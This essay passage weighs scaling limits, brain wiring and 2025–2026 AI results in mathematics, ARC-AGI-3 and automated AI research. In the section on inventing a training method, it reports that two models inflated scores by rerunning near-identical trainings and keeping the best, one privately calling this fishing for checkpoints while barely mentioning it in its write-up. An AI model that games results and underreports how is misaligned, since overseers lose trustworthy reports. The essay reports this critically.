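Extra capacity may bring diminishing returns, which is one reason to doubt that it leads to new kinds of thought. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error fell by about 16 percent for every tenfold increase in parameters, provided it had enough data and training. A thousandfold increase would cut the error by only about 41 percent. Small improvements can still have large effects, though. If a proof needs 50 correct steps, raising the reliability of each step from 95 to 99 percent raises the chance of a correct proof from 8 to 61 percent. That would look like a leap to anyone who saw only the finished proofs, but it requires no new kind of thought. Small improvements could also explain some of the gap between apes and children.

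Biological brains face diminishing returns as they grow. If every unit in a network connects directly to every other, 100 units need 9,900 connections and 1,000 units need 999,000. Wiring therefore takes up more of the volume of larger brains, from 9 percent in pygmy marmosets to about 35 percent in people. In *Evolution of the human brain*, Michel Hofman estimates that a human brain of the present design would reach its greatest processing power at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times its current size. Beyond that, longer delays and thinner connections would outweigh the benefit of extra neurons.

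Making the brain's parts smaller wouldn't help much either. Scientific American reports that nerve fibres thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres would constantly fire by accident. It also reports that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 percent faster.

These limits help to explain why brains stopped growing, but they don't apply to machines in the same way. The fastest fibres take at least a thousandth of a second to carry a signal across the cortex. A signal in electronic hardware could travel 150 kilometres in that time, at the speed Cannell gives. Moving data takes computers time and power too, so they have their own version of the wiring problem, but it only becomes a problem at a far larger size. Computers can also follow many lines of thought at once. Meister told Scientific American that it is a deep mystery why people can follow only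 one.

Upgrading people might be much harder than upgrading machines. Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant would let its owner communicate with a computer at only about 10 bits a second, which a telephone already allows. Zador also suspects that neural engineering will never get around the limit. If they are right, it seems doubtful that people can speed up their own thinking with the technology that speeds up machines, as Deutsch expects them to.

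The best objection to the extrapolation is Deutsch's point that people already make up for their limited memory with pencil and paper. Hardly anyone can follow the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" when they hear it, but with a pencil most people can work out that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed. More memory would have saved them a minute, but it wouldn't have given them an idea they couldn't otherwise have had.

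But this works because the reader already knows the rule. Finding an unknown rule is harder because nobody knows which notes to compare, and the number of combinations grows quickly, as it does with Fodor's million beliefs. If a discovery depends on three facts together, a scientist with 1,000 facts in a notebook has about 166 million combinations to check, which would take more than 50 years without a break at ten seconds each. Good judgement about where to look greatly shortens the search, as it does for Aaronson's simulated Einstein, but it can't help with a connection that nobody has reason to suspect. A mind that could hold all 1,000 facts at once might simply notice the connection.

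Notes also help only a mind that can use them, so a pencil would not help a chimpanzee do algebra. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues found that prompting a language model to write out its reasoning step by step improved its answers only if the model had around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. By 2025, however, developers had trained models with fewer than two billion parameters to reason usefully in writing, largely by having them learn from the written reasoning of bigger models. The size a model needs to benefit from written reasoning therefore depends heavily on how it is trained.

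## Whether machines that learn generally have surpassed people

Each view of the human mind led to predictions about machines, and the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are the best test of them so far. Cannell and others who think the brain has one learning procedure expected one method to produce most skills, given enough data and computing power. The evolutionary psychologists' view suggested that engineers would have to build many specialised parts. LeCun expected specialised systems to beat general ones, and Deutsch thought that programs like today's could not create explanations.

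### One design for text, pictures and movement

Nearly all the leading systems use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 to improve translation. A transformer represents each token in a sequence as a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each list with information from the others, and it calculates from the lists themselves how much to take from each. In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big," a trained network can update its numbers for "it" mostly from those for "trophy".

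Tokens can represent images and movements as well as words. In 2020 Google researchers cut photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as a token, so a picture 224 pixels wide and high became a sequence of 196 tokens. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 represented each movement of a robot arm as eight whole numbers, including how far to move and how far to close the gripper. A model that had already learned from text and pictures could then learn to output movements in the same way as words.

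One basic training method works for text, code and robot movements. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program calculates

error = −log₂(probability assigned to the token that came next)

A probability of one half gives an error of 1, and one eighth gives 3. The program adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error and repeats this over trillions of tokens. (Many image generators instead learn by removing noise from pictures.) Developers then add reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers on problems that a computer can check. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that developers first got this stage working on school mathematics and simple coding, and that it now helps in many other fields.

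Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists in October 2026 that recent advances in mathematics, biology and robotics all rest on the same technology, and in most cases on the same model (*Import AI 477*, 2026). This is roughly what supporters of a single learning procedure predicted, since nobody had to build separate modules for number theory and chemistry. LeCun's expectation has held up in some areas, as dedicated chess programs still play far better than language models.

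Human design still matters a lot. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data accounted for more of the improvement than better designs, mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. People also decide which results to reward.

### Three discoveries in mathematics

The strongest case that machines have surpassed people is in mathematics, where they have solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. A machine's discovery might come from working faster, knowing more fields, or having kinds of ideas that people don't.

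In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, a point in the middle has four partners at that distance. If the grid shrinks until five steps make one unit, the same point has twelve. Four are five steps away along the grid lines, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Other spacings give more partners as the grid grows, but the number rises extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed *d* above zero, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n*^(1 + *d*) once *n* is large enough.

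In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. It used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers, to build arrangements that exceed *n*^(1 + *d*) for one particular *d* and arbitrarily large *n*. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), this was the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, which shows that people could follow it. The discovery was in applying existing number theory to this problem. That looks like an advantage of breadth, because few people know both fields well enough to try combining them.

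Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem and that the model worked on it during the World Cup final. The conjecture concerns maps that turn some numbers into others by adding and multiplying. It stated that if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place.

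The counterexample turns three numbers into three others, and it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the third output is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which for the second point gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirms the example with a proof-checking program.

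The mathematician Terence Tao analysed the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and thought brute force was very unlikely to find it. The Jacobian determinant, which is used to show that nearby points stay apart, has to be constant. For formulas this complicated, 1,329 of its coefficients must therefore be zero (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip), but the three formulas have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

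A geometric explanation came afterwards. The number 30 can be written as a prime times a product of two primes in three ways: 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6. Similarly, a cubic polynomial can usually be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, so multiplying three different pairs gives the same result. With suitable scaling, the three pairs always stay apart, so a small change to one never turns it into another. The last step is to choose a set of pairs that is equivalent to the three-dimensional space in the conjecture. Tao shows that one choice works but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

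Mathematicians can follow nearly everything about this result, and its ingredients are fairly elementary. A blind search looked unpromising, so speed alone doesn't explain the result. The example was a new idea by ordinary mathematical standards, but people understood it easily once they had it.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that count is off by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that this error can't exceed about 1.1 million, and it sets a similar limit for larger numbers.

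On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that independently written checkers accepted the proof. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the theorem proved in Lean is exactly the Riemann hypothesis.

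The proof is hard for people to follow. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at two minutes a page would take about four years of full-time work. Williams writes that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet judge whether it contains new ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

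A person helped the machine find the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one that might let him combine two ideas, and he says Claude made a key suggestion towards the end. Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a person reached the same result at about the same time, with a proof that others can read.

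In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American reports that the model used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians said they had learned little from the solution. In the cases where anyone can tell, machines have mostly taken human ideas further than people had.

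These results are awkward for Deutsch. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture gave mathematicians an argument they could follow and learn from, and it's hard to see what else a mathematical explanation should do. Deutsch could fairly object that the Riemann proof, as it stands, explains nothing because nobody can read it. He can also point out that people set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes.

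### Inventing a training method

Machines have done much worse at inventing new ways to build AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on a GPU and asked them to invent, without internet access, a better way to train a language model after its basic training. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

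Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it slowed training. At similar training times, it achieved only 15 percent, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a method has no effect and chance makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote in its working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

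Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The comparison is harsh in one way, because Epoch could choose SDPO knowing it had succeeded, and most human research projects don't produce anything as good. It would be fairer to give the same task and computing time to several researchers who hadn't seen the paper. But the misleading write-ups are a serious weakness whatever the comparison, because someone has to check everything. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended projects.

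The contrast with mathematics may arise because a proof checker accepts or rejects each step at once, whereas a training experiment takes hours and gives a noisy result. Patel thinks AI research has plenty of good measures too, such as a model's error on text it hasn't seen. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, replies that most of the work is defining a measure that a machine can't cheat.

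### Games without instructions

François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system deals with something unfamiliar. In ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. A player scores 100 percent by finishing every level with no more actions than a baseline taken from people playing for the first time.

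| Model | Month | Standard set-up | Reasoning carried between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The last two columns differ in the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and sends its actions back. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes for itself, while the other also keeps the model's earlier reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore attributes the near-perfect result to the harness.

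That seems too strong. The second harness contains no information about the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and that it worked out the games' rules and wrote them down in its own shorthand. The lower scores are still useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms.

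Other harnesses contain more human guidance. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes models write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what has happened in the game, and use it to plan. Sol scored about 13 percent on the public games without this harness and 95 percent with it, with no change to its connections. Public games are a weaker test because developers can study them in advance. Even so, Sol evidently had abilities that it didn't use until people gave it a method of investigation.

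Hand-built parts can help too. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver they wrote for the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It has no neural network, but it has built-in pattern detectors, loosely like Spelke's core knowledge. It scored 13 percent on the public puzzles. When they combined it with the previous year's best neural solution, the two together scored 32 percent on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. By December the winning entry had reached 91 percent. The organisers are now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether a system can create new ideas.

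### Lasting memory and learning on the job

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes its author asking Claude, a couple of days after Alpöge's discovery, what mathematicians used to believe about the Jacobian conjecture. Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample. A model of the same family had just found one, but Claude had no information from that conversation in this one.

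Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured this weakness in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. They divided general intelligence into ten abilities, based on a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but both got zero for storing long-term memories. A model could score 90 percent and still forget everything it learned each day, so the separate scores matter more than the total.

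Patel said in November 2026 that GPT-6 was still a narrow intelligence because it couldn't be his video editor, even though it could solve Millennium Prize problems. A human editor gradually learns what an employer likes, and Patel thinks lacking such basic learning abilities makes current models worse than people at almost everything. He also says people master new video games much faster than AIs do. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against this for small puzzle games, though a commercial game that takes forty hours may be different.

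Tests of ordinary work give him some support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Developers can partly make up for the missing memory by letting a model keep notes or search a record of its past work. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won a prize in 2026 for giving a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. Notes work well for facts but may work less well for skills, since reading advice about editing is a poor substitute for a year of practice. Retraining the model on its new experience could help with skills, but can also make it worse at things it already does well.

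### Whether they are already generally intelligent

In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already had human-level general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection, mastery of every task or a human way of thinking. No person is perfect or masters every task, so it would be unfair to require either of machines. They cited a 2025 version of Turing's test in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be.

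OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went nearly as far at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, saying "Welcome to the AGI era." In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) called Astra "proto-AGI" instead, objecting that nobody had shown that it could cope reliably with everything real life involves, produce its own inventions, or outdo people at most paid work. No one person could meet the last requirement, but the other two are reasonable, and the Epoch test supports the doubt about invention.

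Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "general". If it means broadly skilled, Chen and colleagues have a strong case, since no person knows as many fields as a leading model. A general learning system, however, has to acquire skills. People continue to do this as they work, but a finished model does it only to a limited extent, within a conversation or with the help of notes. Most of the model's learning happens earlier, in a training process that developers set up and run. The network and that process together make a general learning system, and the model that people use is mostly its product.

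### Why this is only indirect evidence about brains

A machine's success at a task can disprove the claim that no general learner could do it. Tooby and Cosmides argued that a purely general mechanism would face too many options to choose between, but transformers now handle open-ended problems without inherited modules. However, this doesn't show that brains handle such problems the same way.

Language models may also have learned the results of people's evolved modules from human writing, and they train on far more words than any child hears. Engineers have tried a great many network designs and kept those that worked, so some of a successful network's biases come from a process a little like natural selection.

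Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the internal activity of some transformers predicted people's brain responses to sentences almost as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. This suggests that transformers and brains may represent sentences in similar ways. But some untrained networks also did fairly well, so similar learning can't fully explain the match.

The machines' weaknesses are equally indirect evidence about the human mind. Language models' poor lasting memory doesn't show that human memory depends on an inherited module that the models lack. Developers have practical reasons to keep a model's connections fixed, since they can then test it before release and know that it won't change afterwards. Studies of rewired ferrets, monkeys raised without seeing faces and children sorting coloured balls are better evidence about brains than a machine's proof of the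 Riemann hypothesis.
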